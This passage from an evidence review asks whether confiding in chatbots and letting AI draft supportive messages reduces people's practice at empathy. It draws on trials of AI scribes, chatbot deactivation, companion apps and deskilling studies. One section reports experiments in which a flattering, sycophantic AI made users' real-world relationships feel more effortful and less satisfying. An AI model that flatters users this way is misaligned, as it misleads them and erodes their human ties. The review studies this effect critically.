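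The most relevant trials so far involve AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) surveyed 263 American clinicians before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, but the study had no control group. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar et al., 2025) randomised when each of 66 clinicians in Wisconsin received a scribe. They reported less exhaustion and less disengagement from other people when they had one.

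The second result is more relevant to empathy than it sounds, because the disengagement questions ask whether the job has made clinicians feel less empathetic with patients. But the clinicians rated themselves and knew whether they had the scribe. A scribe also takes over typing rather than comforting, so we can't learn much from either trial about a chatbot that consoles patients.

Relief from strain could matter outside hospitals too. If the student calls the same friend every night for a month, the friend may start letting the calls go to voicemail. He might answer more warmly if the student talked to a chatbot instead on half of those nights. But most people don't have a friend in crisis every night, and someone who gets two such calls a year has very little strain to relieve.

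### The fall and rise of students' empathy scores

In 2011, Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing published *Changes in Dispositional Empathy in American College Students Over Time*. They combined 72 samples, totaling nearly 14,000 students who rated themselves on the same questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. Over that period, empathic concern, which is close to compassion, fell by about 0.65 standard deviations, and perspective taking fell by about 0.44. The fall was steepest after 2000.

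News reports that students had become 40% less empathic greatly overstated the fall in their scores. The number seems to come from percentiles. A fall of 0.65 standard deviations moves the average student from the 50th percentile to about the 26th, which is roughly half as high, but it is only about 0.4 points on the questionnaire's five-point scale.

Many people blamed technology, and the researchers listed media use and online friendships among the possible causes. It was a natural guess, since students had been moving their social lives online during the 2000s.

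*Empathy Trends in American Youth Between 1979 and 2018*, by Konrath and other colleagues, extended the data and found that, after the earlier decline, both empathic concern and perspective taking had been rising since about 2008. Smartphones and social media became part of almost every student's day during those years. If technology had caused the decline, we would expect scores to have kept falling.

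The rise in empathy scores doesn't prove that phones are harmless, because scores might have risen faster without them. Many things affect a national average, including recessions, changes in who goes to college and how willing people are to describe themselves as caring. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, soon after the pandemic had disrupted young people's friendships and schooling, so if scores fall in the years after that, the timing alone will be weak evidence that AI is the cause.

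A steady average would also be poor evidence that AI does no harm. Suppose the 10% of adults who use chatbots for emotional support each lost half a standard deviation of empathy. The national average would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations, which most surveys would miss. It would be more useful to know whether empathy fell most among the people who relied most on AI, and whether it fell only after they started using it.

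### How AI relief would affect each kind of loss

The same AI system could help an overworked nurse but hold back a teenager who is still learning to comfort people. The entries on atrophy and failure to develop depend on P1 and P2 being true.

| | Cause | Time course | What might reverse it | What AI relief would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrophy | Too little practice of an ability the person once had | Probably months or years, and perhaps longer for a lifelong skill | Renewed practice, probably faster than learning the first time | Make it worse if AI takes over the comforting; relief from paperwork would not cause it |
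| Erosion under strain | Overload, distress or a harsh workplace culture, despite constant practice | Possibly weeks or months after the strain begins | Rest, a lighter load, emotional support or better role models | Help if overload is the cause; do little about a harsh culture |
| Failure to develop | Too little practice while the ability should be forming | Years, and perhaps unnoticed until someone needs comfort | Teaching and practice, for the first time | Make it worse if AI takes over the conversations the person would have learned from |

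## Whether AI support reduces the support people give one another

When people confide in AI instead of a friend, as supposed in P3, much of the lost practice at empathy is practice the friend would have had. How much practice friends lose depends on how many troubles people stop sharing with one another.

### Counting the lost conversations

Suppose 100 people each have four troubles a month and tell each trouble to one other person in the group. That gives the group 400 occasions to listen each month, an average of four per person. If 25 of these people start taking half of their troubles to AI instead, 50 of their 100 troubles go to AI, and the group loses 12.5% of its occasions to listen.

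The loss in listening probably won't be spread evenly. If it were, everyone would listen 3.5 times a month instead of four, including the 75 people who never confide in AI. But if the 25 AI users are a circle of friends who confide only in one another, each of them would listen twice a month instead of four times, and everyone else would still listen four times.

The 12.5% figure also holds only if a person would otherwise have heard all 50 troubles. When someone tells a chatbot a worry they would never have told another person, nobody loses an occasion to listen. If 30 of the 50 are like this, such as a debt someone is ashamed of, the group loses only 20 occasions, or 5%. The group also loses no occasion when someone tells both a chatbot and a friend, though the friend may hear a shorter version.

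AI users can lose practice at listening too. Friends often take turns confiding, and someone who no longer hears the student's troubles may stop sharing his own. A chatbot can't replace that practice because it can't share personal information in return as people do (Stanford University, 2026). If friends keep back one trouble for every two that the AI users stop sharing, another 25 occasions are lost, which brings the total to 75 out of 400, or nearly 19%. Each AI user then hears one fewer trouble a month for this reason alone.

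This second loss depends on the friendship. If the student always did the calling and the friend never brought up his own troubles, there is nothing for the friend to stop sharing. A quiet month probably won't change much if they have confided in each other for ten years.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also suggest, in *Living with AI Companions*, that people who turn to companion chatbots may give less time and attention to partners, relatives and friends, who then have fewer chances for support and shared experiences. They think that if enough people do this, it could weaken the networks of mutual help and trust that communities depend on.

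### How one conversation affects the next choice

Shi and colleagues think that confiding in AI makes people more likely to do so again, just as someone who confides in a kind colleague tends to choose the same colleague next time. This is called path dependence. They expect it to be stronger with AI than with people because a chatbot, unlike a colleague, is never busy or distracted.

Most of the same researchers tested the idea in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Participants recalled a good or bad emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two-thirds chose AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI or another participant, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was.

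Each pair chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. AI and human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covers the 944 people who did the sharing.

Random assignment matters because people who like talking to AI usually choose it, so their good experiences may only show that they got what they wanted. Participants rated the AI conversations as more empathic and enjoyable than the human ones only if they had wanted to talk to AI. The AI scored as equally empathic towards both groups on an automated rating, so the difference seems to come from how people received its replies.

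Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The gap appeared whether people had first wanted a person or AI.

Most of the gap between the two groups seems to have come from people who talked to a stranger and then became more willing to do so again, rather than from AI drawing people away from one another. In the human group, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% afterward. In the AI group, about 68% had already said they preferred AI, and talking to it hardly changed that share.

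This comparison is rough. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and the software moved people to the AI group if it couldn't find them a human listener within three minutes. The study also lacked a group that talked to nobody, which would have shown how much each kind of conversation affected people.

Fear of judgement could explain why the human conversations had such an effect. People who chose AI had expected a human listener to be much more judgemental than a chatbot. But participants who talked to a person found the listener 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, on a seven-point scale. Students who confide only in a chatbot don't have the chance to learn this.

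These human listeners were strangers who typed about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. A friend, unlike a stranger, knows the student's family and will still be around next week, which could make him more comforting or more embarrassing to talk to.

Shi and colleagues ran a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people chatted with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one option, and the human option wasn't limited to strangers. Overall, the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, while the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%.

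| Assigned topics | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 80.5% | 75.1% | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the people who discussed non-personal topics are the best comparison group. Preference for a human fell about nine percentage points more among people who discussed personal topics, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. People who had open-ended conversations, which were closest to ordinary use, became clearly more willing to choose AI, but their preference for a human fell so little that the drop could have been due to chance.

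The style of the conversations may matter too. People whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. But someone who is starting to prefer AI probably tells it more about their feelings, which gives it more to validate.

The main limitation is that these are stated preferences rather than records of whom people called. Someone can choose "chatbot" on a survey and still call their sister that evening. A month of instructions to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT may also have made it come to mind more easily. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because others missed surveys or daily chats. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT were probably more likely to give up.

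Fang and other researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI also reported this trial in a 2025 paper on loneliness and contact with other people. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

### What changed when people gave up AI

The best evidence that AI reduces contact between people comes from an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked dozens of AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices.

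The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the experiment | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
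| Social interactions per day, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising per day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |

These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move the average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. But the differences in daily interactions and socialising time grew over the two weeks, so a longer break might have had a larger effect.

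The experiment supports a broad version of P3, in which using AI reduces contact between people. It is much weaker evidence about confiding, because most participants used AI for practical things. About 84% said that productivity was their most frequent use, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues measured how supported participants felt, but not their empathy or how much support they gave others.

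At the end, the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. In 7.7% of the answers, people mentioned turning to a person for something they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues.

Asking an aunt for a recipe can lead to practice in empathy, because she may mention that her hip is getting worse and need someone to listen. If people find emotional support from AI unintentionally while drafting emails, they probably find human support in much the same way. A student who uses ChatGPT only for coursework could then lose chances to comfort classmates by no longer asking them for help. The trial doesn't show how often this happens.

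The exact size of the effects is also uncertain. Participants knew they had given up AI, and people who make a sacrifice for two weeks may look for benefits. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in other ways. To qualify, participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which could have excluded the people who rely most on a chatbot for comfort.

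The heaviest daily users didn't benefit most from stopping, though we would expect them to if AI reduced contact simply by taking up hours that people would otherwise spend together. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, perhaps because AI had become a deeper part of their routines, as Zhao and colleagues suggest.

### What changed when people were given a chatbot

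An experiment that gave people a companion chatbot found no clear effect on their social lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 of them finished.

The two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or in "social health", a scale that covers how people feel about their community and the things they do with others. They also did not differ in whether they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

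The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than the word-game players did. After a week they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the players. The gap was similar after two weeks, but by the end of the third week it was no longer reliable. Perhaps using Replika reminded people that they wanted company, or perhaps it didn't satisfy that wish. Either explanation would count against the idea that chatbots quickly stop people from wanting one another's company.

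People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to think it had helped their relationships, but they did not score reliably higher on social health. They may have enjoyed the conversations and assumed that their relationships had benefited too.

This result doesn't contradict the deactivation experiment. A trial with 155 people can reliably detect only differences between groups of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed effects as small as the ones Zhao and colleagues found. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants, for security reasons, not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive, so many may not have told it about the troubles they would normally take to a friend.

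In a larger set of experiments, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how a chatbot responds to people's troubles. The experiments compared an AI that affirmed whatever users thought with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides.

In one experiment, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice about a personal situation, then discussed it with one of the two AIs. Those who got the flattering AI felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected it to take more effort to be understood by the person they had named (by 0.18 standard deviations). For the same reasons, the student might not make the call after a bad day, and the other person would lose a chance to listen.

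Ibrahim and colleagues then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI talked to it 12 times about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the flattering AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent about as much time with other people.

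These results lend some support to Turkle's claim that people start to judge one another by what a chatbot can deliver. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. For people who used the flattering AI, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in social satisfaction.

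Both groups used AI, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of flattery and can't show whether people who confide in AI see less of their friends than people who don't. Time together is also a poor measure of support, since two friends can spend every Friday evening together while one of them shares her worries only with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that people may have fewer or shallower conversations with each other, which could affect how they give support as well as receive it.

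### People who already use AI companions

People who rely heavily on AI companions tend to have fewer close relationships or spend less time with others. It is hard to tell which came first.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters and other personas. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it. But in the chat histories that 237 users shared, about 80% of the sessions involved emotional or social support.

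Users with fewer close relationships were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and more willing to tell chatbots personal things. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship, and single people were slightly less likely to name it than people in relationships. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being.

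One explanation for the link is social compensation, in which people with few confidants turn to a chatbot instead. If so, many of the troubles they tell it would otherwise have gone unheard, and their friends lose little practice at giving support. But if the chatbot came first and the friendships faded afterwards, their friends may have lost a lot of practice. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, and Stanford HAI covered it under the title *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which goes further than this evidence supports.

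In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, though the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.17). The researchers interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people, but they measured that time only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Some users may have spent most of their time alone before they tried a chatbot.

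The same study offers mixed evidence on whether using chatbots makes people more likely to keep using them. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used chatbots more for companionship a year later and told them more personal things. But something other than their earlier use may explain this, and about a quarter of those who returned for the second survey had stopped using chatbots.

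Repeated measurements are better for working out what came first. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

Folk and Dunn found that people tended to use social chatbots more after feeling less socially connected. More chatbot use also predicted more loneliness later, but only on a single question about emotional isolation. It didn't reliably predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. The lack of a reliable decline is mild evidence against P3, since people who had stopped turning to one another would probably feel less connected. But Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory,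 and people can feel connected without being asked for help.

A Chinese survey came closer to measuring requests for support. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,090 people into five groups by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 who got the most emotional support and companionship from AI scored lowest for seeking support from people (1.82) and for receiving it (1.76). The group that got the least support of any kind from AI scored 3.68 and 3.58.

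That is a big difference, but the people who got the most comfort from AI also said they had the least need for support. If they had gone to AI because they needed comfort and had nobody to ask, we would expect them to report a high need. Perhaps AI had met that need, or perhaps some people tend to give low answers to every question about their lives. Wang-Sun and colleagues present the results as descriptive and did not test the correlations.

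One set of experiments addresses the question of cause but does not settle it. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes the research, which Gupta, Saxena and Kataria published in *Psychology & Marketing*. In the first experiment, 167 university students read a scenario in which they talked to a chatbot with either high or low emotional intelligence. Those with the more emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but worse social well-being, which includes the quality of face-to-face relationships. In a second experiment, with 350 students, the effects were larger when students imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality.

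But these students were only imagining the conversations, so their answers are better evidence of what they expect such a chatbot to do to them than of what it does. The researchers also collected public comments about Replika from people who said they used it. One user wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". This comment directly describes a chatbot taking time away from friends, but people who post about an app may not be typical of its users.

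### How much practice could disappear

None of these studies counted how often people comforted one another, so any estimate of the lost practice involves guesswork. One could start with Pew's count of adults who use chatbots for emotional support. If these users have as many troubles as everyone else and take half of them to AI, the loss depends on how many of those troubles they would otherwise have taken to another person.

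| Group | Share who use AI for support | Loss if people would have heard all of those troubles | Loss if people would have heard half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| US adults under 30, if they confide only in one another | 20% | 10% | 5% |

On these figures, an average adult who used to hear four troubles a month would now hear 3.8 or 3.9, and an adult under 30 would hear 3.6 or 3.8. The actual losses could easily be smaller, since many people who use AI for support probably bring it far fewer than half of their troubles. They could also be larger if friends stop confiding in return, or if practical uses of AI remove the small exchanges in which troubles come up.

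So P3 is probably true of confiding, but on average people are likely to lose only a little practice at giving support. Someone whose practice comes mostly from one person could lose much more. If the student was the only person who confided in the friend, and now confides only in a chatbot, the friend no longer has anyone to comfort.

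## When AI writes the supportive message

The man who sends his bereaved colleague a condolence note written by a chatbot is still contacting her, so counting their messages would not reveal any lost practice. In his case, P3 is true if the AI does work he would otherwise have done himself.

### What he hands over

Writing the note himself takes five steps. He notices that she has been quiet since the funeral and might like to hear from him. He works out what she probably feels, which could be grief, relief, guilt or mostly tiredness. He chooses what to say, perhaps a memory of her father or an offer to take her Thursday meetings, and then decides how to word it. When she answers, he reads her reply for signs of whether he got it right.

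How many of these steps he skips depends on what he asks the AI to do.

| Step | AI suggests a phrase | AI rewrites his draft | AI writes the whole note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that she may want support | He does it | He does it | He does it |
| Working out what she feels | He does it | He does it, though AI may change the emphasis | Mostly AI |
| Choosing what to say | Mostly him | Shared | AI, unless he gives it details |
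| Wording it | Shared | Mostly AI | AI |
| Reading her reply | He does it | He does it | He does it, but she is replying to AI's words |

He could do more than the last column suggests. To get a good note, he might tell the chatbot that she and her father hadn't spoken for years, which requires thinking about her situation. He could also do less, by pasting her reply into the chatbot and asking what to say next.

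*ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examined accounts of AI use in romantic relationships and found that people most often described it as translation: they supplied the feeling and AI put it into words. Feeling empathy and expressing it seem to be separate skills. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), how empathic people rated themselves had no clear relationship with how empathically they wrote.

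But the steps are hard to separate. If he gets stuck on a sentence, it may be because he hasn't worked out whether she is heartbroken or relieved, and looking for the right word makes him think about it. If a chatbot supplies the sentence, he loses that reason to think about how she feels.

*From Content to Strategy* (2026) studied people who ask AI how to handle a conversation but write the messages themselves. Participants said this had improved their empathy and communication skills, although some began to doubt themselves. These are self-reports, but the self-doubt could matter because less confident people chose empathy less often in the card experiments by Cameron and colleagues.

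The design of the software also affects how involved people feel. Bui and Salavath (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, had 401 people write about gratitude with an AI that either asked a reflective question when they paused or offered text to insert. People found the inserted text easier to use, but those who accepted more of it felt less in control of their writing. It is unclear which came first, since people who weren't very involved may have accepted more suggestions.

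### Drafted replies to patients

A doctor who approves AI drafts all day hands over the same steps far more often. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 65 patients' questions with answers physicians posted on a public forum. Coders who didn't know who had written each answer found more validation, reassurance and signs of listening in ChatGPT's. The biggest difference was that the physicians seemed much more rushed.

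A doctor who had no time to write reassuring messages may lose little practice by switching to AI drafts, but one who used to write careful replies would lose more.

White, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Empathic AI for Patient-Centered Cancer Care*, reviewed 44 studies, some of which reported that AI helped clinicians explain difficult information with empathy. They conclude that AI's ability to build "true empathic capacity remains contested". Some studies also raised the concern that relying on AI could erode clinical intuition.

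### A trial of suggested phrases

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment, run before ChatGPT existed, with 300 users of TalkLife, a website where people support one another through mental health problems. The researchers gave everyone a short lesson in empathy and asked them to answer ten real posts from people seeking help. They randomly assigned 139 participants to a group that could get suggestions from an AI system called HAILEY, while the other 161 wrote alone.

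HAILEY suggested edits to the participant's own draft. If someone answered a post about a stressful job with "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest "It must be a real struggle!" instead. The participant could accept the suggestion, reword it or ignore it.

Other TalkLife users preferred the HAILEY group's replies 47% of the time and the unassisted replies 37% of the time, and rated them equal the rest of the time. Software that scored empathy from 0 to 6 gave the HAILEY group an average of 1.77, compared with 1.48 for the unassisted group. The gain was 19.6%, but only 0.29 points, and both averages were low.

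The gain was larger among the 91 participants who said they found the writing hard. In this group, those with HAILEY scored 39% higher than those without it (1.74 versus 1.25). Among everyone else, the difference was 12%. Participants reported difficulty only at the end, so having HAILEY could have affected who reported it. But the gain was also larger among the 95 people with no experience of peer support, whom the researchers had identified before the writing began.

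Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants did not rely on HAILEY too much, since fewer than 3% consulted it and used its suggestions for every post. I am less reassured, because a session of about 20 minutes is too short for a habit to form. When participants used suggestions, they mostly clicked them straight into the reply. By contrast, many of the young adults in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) said they disliked the idea of sending AI's words unchanged, but they may behave differently when they can insert a suggestion with a click.

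The trial did not test how people replied once HAILEY's help was removed. Participants went straight from the tenth reply to a questionnaire, in which 70% said they felt more confident about supporting people. One wrote that they had realised they tended to offer suggestions before showing empathy. These signs are hopeful, but two more replies without HAILEY would have been much better evidence of whether people had learned anything.

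### Writing without the AI afterwards

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* that live suggestions like HAILEY's can distract learners and encourage them to rely on AI too much. They cite studies in which learners did worse once the AI was gone, and their own system gives feedback only after the person has replied. But no published trial seems to have given people live help with supportive messages and then tested them without it. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of writing.

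Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. Members of the public had predicted the opposite. The researchers point out that AI can provide good, personalised examples just when people need them. That might help with condolence notes too, because most people seldom write one and have seen few good ones. But writing a cover letter doesn't involve recognising that someone is grieving, so this result is mainly about choosing what to say and how to word it.

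*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people wrote texts such as performance reviews and welcoming emails. AI improved the texts, but the improvement did not carry over to other tasks that people later did alone.

Customer service is a closer match in one way, because the customer is often upset. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al.) found that AI assistance helped customer service workers learn, and that customers became more polite. During unexpected AI outages, the workers were still more productive than before they had the AI, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Part of that gain may have come from their additional experience on the job. Productivity is also a poor measure of empathy, since a worker can resolve a complaint quickly without understanding the customer.

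### Coding and arithmetic

For their own experiment, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The developers who had AI scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

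How people used the AI seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin sorted the users into six groups. The three groups that relied on AI to write or fix their code had average scores between 24% and 39%. The three that asked for explanations or tried to understand the code had averages between 65% and 86%. But each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the high scorers might have learned more whichever approach they used.

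The study's main weakness is that the quiz came immediately after a single short session, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted or whether the AI users would have caught up after a week of working with Trio. The quiz also measured how well people learned something new, so it isn't evidence that they lost skills they already had.

In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, which most adults have learned to do before. Some of them had help from an AI that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The first experiment found a wider gap (57% against 74%), but the researchers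 had excluded more of the weakest people from the group without AI.

The 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems. They also skipped 13% of problems, compared with 7% for people without AI. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. If the same thing happens with messages, a man who is used to instant drafts might send his colleague a heart emoji instead of working past the first awkward sentence.

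These people probably hadn't forgotten how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The final problems were harder than the ones in the initial test. The people without AI had just practised on 11 other problems, while those who asked for answers had mostly missed that practice.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and the advantage was still there a week later. Perhaps they used AI as a tutor because they had to understand a topic, not just finish a problem.

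Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after it was removed. They may have asked because they found the puzzles hard. But the researchers also found that people's scores with AI overestimated what they could do alone. The colleague could likewise overestimate the man's empathy if she judged it by his note.

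### Colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Some now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. Zhou (2025) reviews their study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

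The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the doctors started using AI with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study does not establish that AI caused the fall of a fifth in three months, though such an effect would be alarming. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, and the patients before and after differed in sex and in how often they had sedation. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

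Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports that the rate with AI was 25.3%, which is also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. This makes the result harder to interpret, because either the doctors had become less careful even when using AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

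Mori also worked on one of those studies, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so the rates in the table can be compared only within each row.

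| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it for other patients | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (Zhou; Healthcare in Europe) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' problem may have been temporary, because they were still switching between working with AI and without it. A doctor who expects AI to mark growths may look less carefully on days when it is off, then readjust once it is gone for good. Both papers mention an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI help.

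The Norwegian study doesn't rule out lasting harm. AI had not improved the experienced doctors' results, so perhaps they had never relied on it. And three of the seven inexperienced doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

### Whether comforting people is similar

The Polish doctors each did about 42 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, while the man might write two condolence notes a year. AI can't take much practice away from him, and whatever skill he has must have survived on that little practice or come from somewhere else. A doctor who answers dozens of patients' messages a week, or a regular volunteer on TalkLife, is much more comparable to the Polish doctors.

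Programmers also get feedback within seconds, through error messages, so an AI that prevents errors removes a lot of learning. The colleague may not reply to the man's note until the next day, and she will probably thank him whatever he wrote. He therefore loses less learning by handing over one note than a programmer does by handing over one task. But if she tells him that a chatbot's note was exactly what she needed, he may conclude that he is good at writing supportive notes.

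In the coding and fractions experiments, people who used AI but kept doing the thinking did about as well as people without AI, or better. HAILEY left most of the thinking to participants, who had to write a draft before it could suggest improvements. An AI that writes the whole note leaves them much less of it. But the colonoscopy study suggests that even partial help may weaken skills, because the Polish doctors still did the whole examination themselves and AI only marked areas on the screen. A doctor who knows that a draft reply is waiting might similarly skim the patient's message and miss that she is frightened.

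The comparison is weakest on practice outside the task. Doctors look for polyps only at work, but the man may also comfort his daughter after school and a friend at the pub, without time to consult a chatbot. Those conversations use all five steps. They won't help much with wording a condolence note, but they should help him stay able to work out what someone feels. Someone who gives nearly all their support by text has less of this protection.

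So the evidence from other skills applies best to people who write supportive messages every day, let AI write most of them from scratch, and seldom comfort anyone face to face. For the man with two notes a year, P3 is true of the notes but makes little difference to how much practice he gets overall.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

There is little evidence that AI harms existing skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian results make lasting loss seem even less likely.

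Randomised experiments provide better evidence that AI can stop people from learning. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who had AI learned less about Trio, a Python library. The fractions results also look more like missed practice than lost ability. But cover-letter writers and students learned more with AI, so the harm seems to depend on whether people use it to avoid the work or to understand it.

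It is also easy to miss when a skill fails to develop. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had not clearly improved either, even though the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average. Perhaps they would have improved without AI, or perhaps they had already learned most of what they were going to, as trainees in another study had after 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group of new doctors who never used AI would have helped to show which explanation was right.

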